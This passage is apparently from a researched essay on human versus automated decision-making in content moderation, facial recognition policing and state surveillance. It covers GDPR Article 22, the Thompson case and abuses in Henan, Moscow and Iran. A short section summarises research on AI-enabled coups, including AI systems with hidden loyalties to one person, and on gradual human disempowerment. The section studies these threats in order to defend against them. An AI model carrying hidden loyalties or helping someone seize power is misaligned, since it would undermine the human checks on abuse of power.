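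Leniency can be biased too. In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at 10 miles per hour over the limit, and officers often spare drivers the higher fine by recording 9 over. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that officers did this less often for minority drivers than for white drivers, and estimated that 42% of the officers discriminated. This is a serious problem for the argument that people should make these decisions because they can show mercy.

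A speed camera applies the same limit to every car that passes. It cannot be more lenient with some drivers than others, and it issues tickets without a roadside conversation that might lead to a search. But people still choose where to put the cameras. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority Black and Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Wide, fast roads may explain some of the difference, since drivers speed more on them. Whatever the cause, a camera programme can burden some neighbourhoods far more than others even when each camera treats all drivers alike.

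The argument is also weaker for facial recognition than for speeding. A radar device measures what the law prohibits, whereas a face-matching system estimates identity, and its error rate can differ between racial groups. An officer still chooses what to do about an alert.

### Huq's well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives a more philosophical defence in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: people might make fewer errors overall, those affected want to take part and hear reasons, machines may reason badly or overlook the individual, and automation may harm third parties. He concludes that none supports a general right. People also make errors, hide their reasons and generalise, so these concerns may justify a better process but don't settle whether a person or a machine should decide.

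Huq instead proposes a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 really do break the rules. Calibration alone is not enough. In the invented example, about one post in a thousand breaks the rules, so a classifier that gave every post a score of 0.001 would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, quoted in Notice & Comment, explains that Huq's standard also includes due process, privacy and equality.

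Equality is hard to combine with calibration. If two groups break a rule at different rates, an imperfect system calibrated for both will generally make different kinds of errors about them, such as wrongly flagging more innocent people in one group. Someone must decide which kind of fairness matters more. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Coglianese notes that Huq accepts that machines may be worse than people at fundamental value choices such as this one.

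Huq is also wary of individual appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in, appeals increase the number of wrong grades. The same could happen on a platform. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 users appeal, including 20 of those wrongly suspended. Reviewers restore 18 of those 20 accounts but also restore 27 that deserved suspension. Wrong outcomes rise from 50 to 59.

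Counting errors this way treats restoring a spammer's account as equally bad as wrongly removing a shopkeeper's. Many people would gladly accept the 27 mistakes to rescue the 18. Huq proposes reviewing how the whole system performs and whether it can improve, which would also help people who never appeal.

Arguments like Huq's have changed the debate. Cox writes in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) that critics have turned most principles that once favoured human decisions into reasons to want a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. She thinks the strongest remaining case for human decisions rests on explanation, because machines have become more capable by using technology that is harder to understand.

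*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, an article about AI judges, argues that we expect judges to reach the right result for the right reason, and that an AI system relying on statistical correlations doesn't do this, however accurate it is. This objection seems convincing for a criminal trial. It is weaker for spam, where most people only want the filter to work, and has almost no force for a speed camera. Deleting a post as hate speech falls in between, because the user is being accused of something.

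Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also think automation favours whatever is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. But they don't think adding a human reviewer solves the problem, since people often review algorithms' output badly.

Huq's right would also be hard for one person to use. Someone police stop by mistake cannot show that the system is badly calibrated without records of thousands of other cases. Only a regulator, a court or a well-funded campaign group is likely to get those records.

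### Does Article 22 cover a deleted post?

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR may limit how far platforms can automate moderation, but it is disputed whether moderation decisions are serious enough for it to apply.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a broad view of Article 22 in its September 2025 draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. It said removing a post could affect a user significantly enough to fall under the article, and that suspending someone for abusing a platform probably affects their rights. Borrowing from the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, it added that a removal would still count as solely automated if a human reviewer "draws strongly" on the algorithm's recommendation.

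Meta objected that the draft would require human review "at an operationally impossible scale" and would conflict with the DSA's requirement to act quickly against illegal content. It argued that Article 22 concerns matters such as credit, jobs and essential medicines, and that removing a post or even suspending an account is not comparable. It also said that appeals already provide meaningful human involvement. Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) similarly called human review in all cases "neither possible nor desirable".

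Meta's comparison is fair for ordinary comments but not for accounts that earn someone a living. Its argument about appeals is also weak, because a machine still made the original decision even if a human reviews it later. Meta also overstated what the draft required, since the draft already placed the DSA's system for reporting illegal content under Article 22's exception for decisions that a law authorises.

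By contrast, EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, asked the EDPB to stress that platforms must assess whether automated moderation is necessary and proportionate, even when they have a legitimate interest in it.

The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026. EDPB (2026) summarises the changes and the 33 consultation responses, 18 of which came from companies and business associations. In the final version, the EDPB recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest and says that the DSA provides the safeguards that Article 22 requires. Google had asked for both changes. The first matters because automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as a user's religion or politics, require either a substantial public interest or the user's explicit consent.

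Platforms therefore have a much clearer legal basis for automated removals, provided that they give reasons and have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints. The EDPB did not accept Meta's request to declare that Article 22 never applies to moderation. It made the change in the section on reports of illegal content, so it is less clear how far the exception covers lawful posts that only break a platform's own rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a user who loses income because of an automated suspension could still take the case to court.

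## The case for supervising the whole system instead of single decisions

A third group of writers cares more about who controls the system than about whether a person or a machine decides each case. By the time a moderator or an officer sees a case, somebody has already chosen the software, the threshold and the watchlist. These writers want the people who make those choices to justify them in advance, publish the results and stop using the system if the results are bad.

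### Ben Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed American tools that score criminal defendants or families. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement about a particular output.

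Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff may depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that the reviewer understands the system, can disagree with it and weighs other evidence.

Green first objects that these safeguards don't work. A company or agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them, and in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Against the other two approaches, he cites experiments and field studies in which people were mostly bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" input sets a standard for it.

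Green's second objection is that an ineffective safeguard makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, its quality matters and a judge's discretion doesn't improve it.

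This second objection depends heavily on the first. If reviewers caught half of a system's mistakes, requiring human review would do real good, even if it also made the system look safer than it was. But Green adds that perfect reviewers still could not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one that expands surveillance.

He therefore proposes that an agency should need approval before using an algorithm for serious decisions. The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line" that no safeguard could excuse. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging by rigorous tests and open access to its code and training data. The algorithm should decide mostly by itself only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion,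 the agency should not use it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would also have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would publish its case for the public or an elected body to approve or reject. Green argues that everyone should assume reviewers will fail until the agency shows otherwise.

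That burden is lopsided, because an agency must prove that an algorithm improves on its staff but can keep using unaided staff without proving anything. Unaided human judgement is not obviously a safe default, given how American police treat Black and Hispanic drivers.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system goes wrong, the nearest person often takes the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers. A car's crumple zone, by contrast, absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

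One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who didn't realise that a valve had stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve.

Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the officers, whose investigative work the chief called "sloppy". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system in a largely Black city.

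Elish's idea explains why adding a reviewer can let managers escape blame, but removing the reviewer wouldn't necessarily make them accountable. If a platform fully automates its bans, its executives can still blame the software unless the law holds them responsible for it.

### Moderation as a system

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that platforms make far too many moderation decisions for anyone to judge them one at a time, and that the most important choices come earlier, such as where to set thresholds and how many staff to hire for each language. She therefore finds it misleading to think of moderation, as people often do, as a sort of court that applies a rule to each post and hears appeals. A successful appeal corrects one decision but may leave its cause in place.

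Douek borrows remedies from the regulation of government agencies. Platforms would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, so that a politician's friends in the company could not stop a post from being removed. They would keep records of how they reach decisions, publish yearly moderation plans and report on whether they had followed those plans. They would also examine complaints in groups to look for a common fault.

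The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, reached similar conclusions by hearing individual cases. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes an Instagram post from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier removed it for nudity, although Meta's rules allowed such images and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. The Board went beyond that post and told Meta to improve how its software reads text in images. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed.

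Another case exposed a fault that no user's appeal would have revealed. Meta relied on news reports to identify non-consensual images, so it had added a fake nude image of an American public figure to its banks of known images, but not one of an Indian public figure. This method doesn't help private people whose cases aren't reported in the news.

These cases suggest that individual review can be used to inspect the system. However, the Board hears only a tiny fraction of the disputes users send it, so a fault may affect people for years before a suitable case turns up.

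### A good average does not help the person it fails

The obvious objection is that lowering next year's error rate does not restore the account of someone a platform has wrongly banned. If 1% of Facebook's 109 million account terminations in the EU in the first half of 2025 were mistakes, an auditor might reasonably call the system accurate even though it had wrongly closed more than a million accounts.

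Green partly agrees. He accepts Binns's argument that justice in the individual case requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, so his proposal leaves such decisions to people. Douek's argument also allows platforms to keep appeals. The objection shows that people need a quick way to get a wrong decision reversed, but not that someone must check every decision beforehand.

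Individual checks also produce much of the evidence that supervisors need. Police in Western Australia learned that nine of their alerts were wrong when officers spoke to the people concerned. A system that acted without such contact might record none of its errors.

### Figures, audits, votes and the power to stop

Publishing error rates is the easiest form of institutional oversight. The DSA requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But a single overall figure can hide large differences between languages. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time in English and 80% in Amharic. If 95% of the test posts are in English and the rest are in Amharic, its overall accuracy is 98%. The Oversight Board wants companies to test their models in all the languages their users speak and to give outside researchers the data to check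 the results.

The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their own risks every year. They must consider how their design and moderation systems could spread illegal content or damage free expression, privacy, elections or public health, and reduce the risks they find. An independent auditor checks their compliance each year. If the auditor's opinion is not wholly positive, the platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The main weakness is that the platform writes the risk assessment and chooses and pays the auditor.

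A regulator can carry out the audit instead. Britain's Information Commissioner audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The Commissioner found that the forces complied better with data protection law when they used live facial recognition than when they ran retrospective searches. Such an audit can show whether a force keeps proper records and has permission to use its images, but it won't necessarily show how often officers stop the wrong person.

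Local votes take place before a department has spent money on a system and grown used to it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed a surveillance ordinance in 2018. A city department that wants a surveillance technology must publish a report on how it would use and govern the technology and what effects it would have. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal. However, a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall on a minority, and social media users have no equivalent vote.

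Finally, somebody needs the power to suspend a system that goes wrong. Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias. It then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume. The pause shows that a police force can suspend its own system, but Essex Police also decided when the problem was solved.

### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

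London's Metropolitan Police has tried to control live facial recognition mainly through limits on watchlists and on where it can be used, and a court has examined those limits. The case began on 23 February 2024, when Shaun Thompson, who volunteers to keep young people out of gangs, walked past a camera near London Bridge station. The system matched him to his brother, whom police wanted for breaching bail after being accused of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

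Judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) record in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist. The officers questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that the stop lasted 30 minutes. It ended after officers checked police computer records about his brother and Thompson showed them a photo of his passport on his phone. Thompson said in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment* that his bank cards and passport had not been enough to convince the officers.

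The human check partly worked. The officers suspected a mistake and did not arrest him, but he still had to prove that he was someone else.

Between January and early September 2024, only 2.1% of the force's alerts were false, or one false alert for every 33,435 faces. These averages don't show that Thompson faced a higher risk than most people. Anyone who closely resembles someone on a watchlist may trigger alerts at camera after camera until police remove the watchlisted person from the list.

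Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force replaced its policy that September and paid him a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* attributes the change to the lawsuit. The new policy removed broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of people already listed. The judges note that the force had decided in March to review the policy, after the stop but before the claim. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

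### What the court decided

Under the new policy, police can use live facial recognition for three purposes: to look for people in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and to find someone whom specific intelligence places at a location. An authorising officer must also judge whether each deployment is proportionate, and must refuse it if a less intrusive method would work. The commander on the ground has "absolute discretion" to suspend or end the deployment.

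The force finds crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each one by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred. A hexagon can qualify if it is in the top quarter of its local command area for crime or for how fast crime is rising. Police can then put cameras there or on access routes within about 300 metres.

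The purpose also determines who goes on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the list can include people suspected of the kinds of offence that are common there. But it can also include anyone wanted by the courts or suspected by police of a serious crime, even if they have no connection to the area.

The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They considered only whether the Metropolitan Police's policy was clear enough to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights, or left officers free to use the cameras as they pleased. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its policies did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The judges in the 2026 case found that the Metropolitan Police's policy made both points clear and that its limits reinforced one another.

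The policy is therefore a real constraint, but the force wrote it and can rewrite it.

The judges said that adding people with no link to the area to a watchlist intrudes no further on innocent passers-by, provided that the list could locate somebody. This is hard to accept, because a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. In a laboratory test of the force's system, cited in the judgment itself, the risk of a wrong flag rose from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 6,000 when the list grew from 1,000 names to 10,000. Police have since raised the match threshold, which makes false alerts rarer but doesn't remove the effect of a longer list. In 2023 and 2024, the force's watchlists held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names.

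The case also shows how poorly individual rights capture the effects of a large system. The judges cited the Court of Appeal's 2020 view that the effect on a passer-by whom police don't stop is negligible, and that it doesn't carry more weight because many others are affected too. Big Brother Watch says the force scanned 4.2 million faces in a year. Under the force's own policy, by contrast, a deployment is harder to justify the more people it affects.

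### What the case left open

The claimants' lawyer told the court they were not calling the scanning unjustified or disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether police need live facial recognition or whether any particular deployment went too far.

The judges also heard very little about discrimination. The claimants suggested that police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges called this risk "no more than faintly asserted" and could not rule the policy unlawful on that basis. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, calls this a missed opportunity, because public bodies have a separate legal duty to consider equality.

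Police records listed watchlists of identical size at different locations, which suggests that officers had reused a list. Reuse would matter because the policy is supposed to fit each list to its purpose and place. The judges agreed that it might have happened, but the claimants had not made it part of their case. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those the force had installed in Croydon, because they did not want to speculate about future uses.

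The two sides still disagree about how much of London the hotspot rule covers. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that police could use the cameras across the vast majority of the city. The judges refused to admit that evidence, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) points out that many busy places do not qualify as hotspots. The 300-metre margin makes the campaigners' claim more plausible. A hexagon covers about 10 hectares, but adding 300 metres around its edge increases the area to about 75 hectares. If hotspots are scattered rather than clustered, police could reach far more than a quarter of an area, although within the margin they could use only the access routes.

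Thompson has said that he will appeal.

### The law that Britain has promised

The government plans to replace this mixture of police force policies and general law with a specific statute. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its decision on 4 November. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs.

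The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people might be in the area. All such technology would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The government would write a binding code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses. In extreme cases, the new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

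This would let an outsider stop a system, but only through a court and after a force had broken the rules. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that 12 campaign groups have asked for a judge or independent authority to authorise every deployment in advance. In February the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, proposed that an independent regulator should approve high-risk uses beforehand, according to Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*. The government's November announcement mentions neither kind of approval.

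Police have kept expanding their use of live facial recognition in the meantime. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. It also plans to use the technology for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that Lord Foster, who chairs a parliamentary committee on justice, asked why ministers have allowed this expansion before passing a law. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied that a legal basis already exists but that 43 police forces need a more consistent one.

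Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. But in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself, how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules.

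## Abuse of power: human enforcers as a restraint, and the case for bans

Auditors, watchdogs and binding codes help much more when the people running a system broadly want it to work lawfully than when those people intend to abuse it. A government that wants to find protesters can do so more easily with more accurate cameras.

Some writers therefore value human enforcers because rulers and companies need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, leak information or deliberately work slowly. This reason has little to do with catching errors.

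### Why rulers need staff

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and nearly 190,000 informers to watch a country of 16 million. So large a staff was expensive, and any of them could warn a neighbour or lose a file. In 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

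Companies face a similar limit. In 2018 someone leaked to The Intercept that Google was building a censored search engine for China. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and Google later dropped the project.

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a law professor and three academics at the US Military Academy turn this idea into advice for governments (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis (working out who is guilty) and action (punishment), and argue that a government that automates one stage should deliberately keep people and delay in the others. For example, if a government uses cameras for surveillance, an officer should review what they flag.

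In an earlier experiment, continuous speed monitoring could have earned a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour's drive, on a route that ordinarily had at most two police cars. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that police would catch only a few offenders, so perfect enforcement changes the effect of those laws. Iowa City followed the advice almost literally in a draft ordinance that barred the city from using cameras or drones to enforce traffic laws unless an officer saw the offence and issued the ticket on the spot.

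Hartzog and colleagues worry mostly about too much enforcement rather than tyrants. But they also point out that people such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King broke laws to change them, and that this would be much harder under perfect surveillance. They concede that keeping police discretion also keeps its biases. They don't say how much inefficiency is enough, except that it depends on the context.

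### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply the argument to its extreme case, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power today must win over soldiers, officials and engineers. If AI systems could do those jobs, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need hardly any of them. Such a leader could build AI systems openly loyal to one person, hide that loyalty in systems other people trust, or keep the most powerful systems within a small group. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as human soldiers can, and experts to test the systems for hidden loyalties.

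*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. A longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that human police and soldiers restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot badly mistreat the population they come from, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, though each ministry that adopts it may only be trying to save money. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them.

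The whole argument depends on four claims:

- Controlling a large population takes many people.
- Enough of them will refuse, leak or go slow when the orders are bad.
- Automation lets rulers manage with fewer people, or with people who don't know what they are enforcing.
- Courts, elections and the press will not make up for the loss.

The claim about refusal is the weakest. Most of the Stasi's employees did their jobs. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went in without him. One person's refusal rarely stops anything unless many others also refuse. Staff can also commit abuses themselves. American prosecutors say that a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up details of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015.

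Automation can also make abuse easier to trace. A computer can log every search, whereas an officer who ignores a friend's offence leaves no record. The log only helps if someone outside the organisation can read it.

The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters for predictions about armies of machines, but much less for surveillance, because governments have already used ordinary phones and cameras in the ways these writers fear.

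### Red codes in Henan

In 2022 Chinese cities controlled COVID-19 with health codes on people's phones. A green code let its holder into stations, shops and offices. A red code meant the holder was or might be infected and had to quarantine.

That April, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported that several depositors saw their codes turn red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station.

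China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the official findings. Two officials at the city's epidemic control centre decided to give the depositors red codes, and asked two other officials and a manager at a data company to carry this out. The five gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside the province. Stations and shops across China already turned away anyone with a red code, so this was enough to restrict the depositors' movement. Without the health code system, the officials would have needed help from police in many other cities to get the same result.

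The article mentions no refusal by any of the three subordinates. The scheme came to light because its victims could see it on their own phones, knew they had followed the rules, and complained online and to journalists. Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors opened an investigation and announced punishments less than a week later. They dismissed the senior official, demoted his deputy and gave demerits to the other three. A national health official then said that nobody should use the codes for any other purpose than COVID prevention (Zhang, 2022, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*).

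This check was real and fast, but it came from within the ruling party. The inspectors complained that the five had damaged the reputation of the health code rules. The national government needed people to trust the codes, so it had its own reason to want the officials punished.

The punishments also failed to end the problem. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) found nine depositors whose codes had turned red again three weeks later, as hundreds were planning another trip to Zhengzhou. One woman's code turned green within minutes of her calling the city's hotline. The city blamed the red codes on "technical issues" during a system upgrade. The authorities also evidently had no trouble finding people willing to use force. The Associated Press reported that depositors faced police at a large protest in Zhengzhou that weekend, and that many were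 hurt as men dragged them away.

### The Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protest. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes how police who monitor the internet found pictures of the protest on Telegram, a messaging app. The pictures did not name Glukhin, but the police identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after his protest. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. People may protest alone in Russia without notifying the authorities, but the court ruled that Glukhin had to give notice because the cardboard figure was a "quickly (de)assembled object".

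Glukhin said the officers told him the metro's facial recognition cameras had found him. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology. The judges in Strasbourg accepted his account, partly because nobody had offered another explanation for how police identified him so quickly. They ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The Russian government had not pointed to any procedure for authorising or supervising such searches, or any limit on who police could look for.

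Unlike the depositors in Henan, people on a Moscow watchlist get no sign of it until an officer stops them.

People carried out every arrest. *The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, quotes court records describing the process. In one case, an operator signalled to an officer at about 19:44 that a man resembling someone on the list was walking through a station, and police detained him on the platform at 19:46. IPI, a press freedom organisation, interviewed a journalist whom police had detained for several hours. The officers knew only that the system had flagged him, not why they were holding him.

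This illustrates the third claim in the argument more clearly than its supporters usually do. Moscow's police kept their officers rather than replacing them with machines, but left them with almost nothing to object to. An officer who knows he is arresting someone over a cardboard figure might hesitate, but one who has only an alert and a description will probably assume there is a good reason for the arrest.

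By August 2023, OVD-Info knew of at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters. In 141 of them, police detained people to prevent a possible protest. Reuters' figures by date show that 121 of these preventive detentions took place on three public holidays in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that the authorities had also started using facial recognition to find men for the military draft.

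Outside checks failed almost completely. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. About 90% of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts in the Reuters data failed. Lower courts rejected every challenge to a facial recognition detention that OVD-Info knew of. Glukhin won at the European Court of Human Rights, but Russia had already left the Council of Europe and refused to comply with such rulings. Eight months after the ruling, according to Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024), the system helped police arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

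### Iran's hijab cameras

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. Street patrols had become risky for the government because bystanders filmed them and sometimes stepped in. In April 2023 police announced that they would use cameras to identify unveiled women and warn them by text message.

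That July, Amnesty International reported, citing police figures, that police had sent almost a million warnings about unveiled women in cars and impounded about 2,000 cars. Much of this relied on number plates, which let the police find the registered owner and send a message without an officer stopping anyone.

But people still did some of the watching. In March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described an app called Nazer, which police and approved members of the public used to report women in vehicles. They entered the place, time and number plate, and the vehicle's owner received a warning. An update let them also report women in taxis, public transport and ambulances. The mission also found facial recognition software at the entrance to a Tehran university, though it is unclear how many women the authorities have identified by face rather than by number plate.

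The government still had willing enforcers, and the app gave it more, who never had to confront the women they reported. The morality police also returned to the streets in July 2023.

No court or regulator stopped the scheme. The UN investigators could document it but had no power inside Iran. Disobedience had more effect. Many women kept appearing unveiled, and in December 2024 Iran's Supreme National Security Council held back a harsher hijab law, apparently for fear of new protests.

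The cases in Henan, Moscow and Iran show that a human in the loop is a weak protection when the humans work for the abuser and don't know, or don't mind, what the order is for. We can't infer from these cases how often enforcers refuse, because orders that nobody carries out rarely make the news.

### Why not just add more supervision?

Campaigners for bans go further than Hartzog and colleagues, arguing that more supervision does little to prevent abuse when the supervisor serves the abuser. In Moscow, a second officer checking each match would have worked for the same police force, and a rule requiring a judge's approval would have sent the request to courts that rejected nearly every complaint.

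Surveillance systems also outlast the purpose that first justified them. The Russian decree behind the metro cameras concerned transport security, but within a few years police were using the cameras against protesters and then to enforce the draft.

Surveillance can do harm even if it never makes a mistake. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that searches such as facial recognition and phone location requests endanger society because they detect crime too well. It accepts that the police will find them irresistible in places where most crimes go unsolved.

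People who expect to be watched may change what they do. The Strasbourg judges warned that using facial recognition to arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from speaking or assembling. A 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel found that young people and people from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were much more likely than others to say they would avoid events with live facial recognition. What people say they will do is weak evidence, but internet traffic provides better evidence. The legal scholar Jon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance in June 2013. Equally good measurements of how people behave in front of street cameras are scarce.

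A ban binds only a government that obeys the law, so it would not have helped Glukhin. The best argument for a ban is that a future government with bad intentions would not inherit watchlist software, trained operators or a habit of scanning crowds. If the country already had cameras, though, the ban would only delay that government, and perhaps not for long. Moscow tested live facial recognition in 2019, and by September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had it.

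### What the campaigners want

The British campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International (2026) sent their demands to the government's consultation on a new facial recognition law. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, published hers the same month in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), which also tracks how the Metropolitan Police has used the technology. EFF has campaigned for years against any government use of it.

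| | Live facial recognition by police | Other facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Big Brother Watch | Ban it | Allow it only in strictly defined circumstances, with rules for companies as well as police |
| Privacy International | Ban it | Ban checks with an officer's handheld device; allow other searches only for listed serious purposes, normally with a judge's prior approval |
| EFF | Ban it | Ban all government use |
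| Garbett | Stop it now; a new law could allow it for the most serious and urgent crimes | Ban live use by companies and other public authorities |

Big Brother Watch starts from the principle that people in Britain do not have to identify themselves to police unless police suspect them of something. Live facial recognition checks everyone's identity first and finds the suspects afterwards. Privacy International argues that scanning whole crowds is never proportionate. It would also ban police from using any facial recognition to identify protesters, journalists' sources or people near polling stations. It would give anyone arrested through the technology a right to know how police had used it, which Glukhin did not have.

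EFF is much stricter here than on content moderation, where it accepts automation and asks for human reviewers and appeals. The difference makes sense if the main danger is deliberate abuse. A city can manage without scanning faces, whereas a platform has to moderate content somehow.

Garbett describes how fast police use of live facial recognition has grown without a vote in Parliament. The Metropolitan Police used it three times in 2020 and 231 times in 2025. Newham's council voted in January 2023 against its use in the borough, and police have since used it there 31 times. This shows how little a non-binding local vote can do, though it does not show that the police are abusing the technology.

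### The police and government reply

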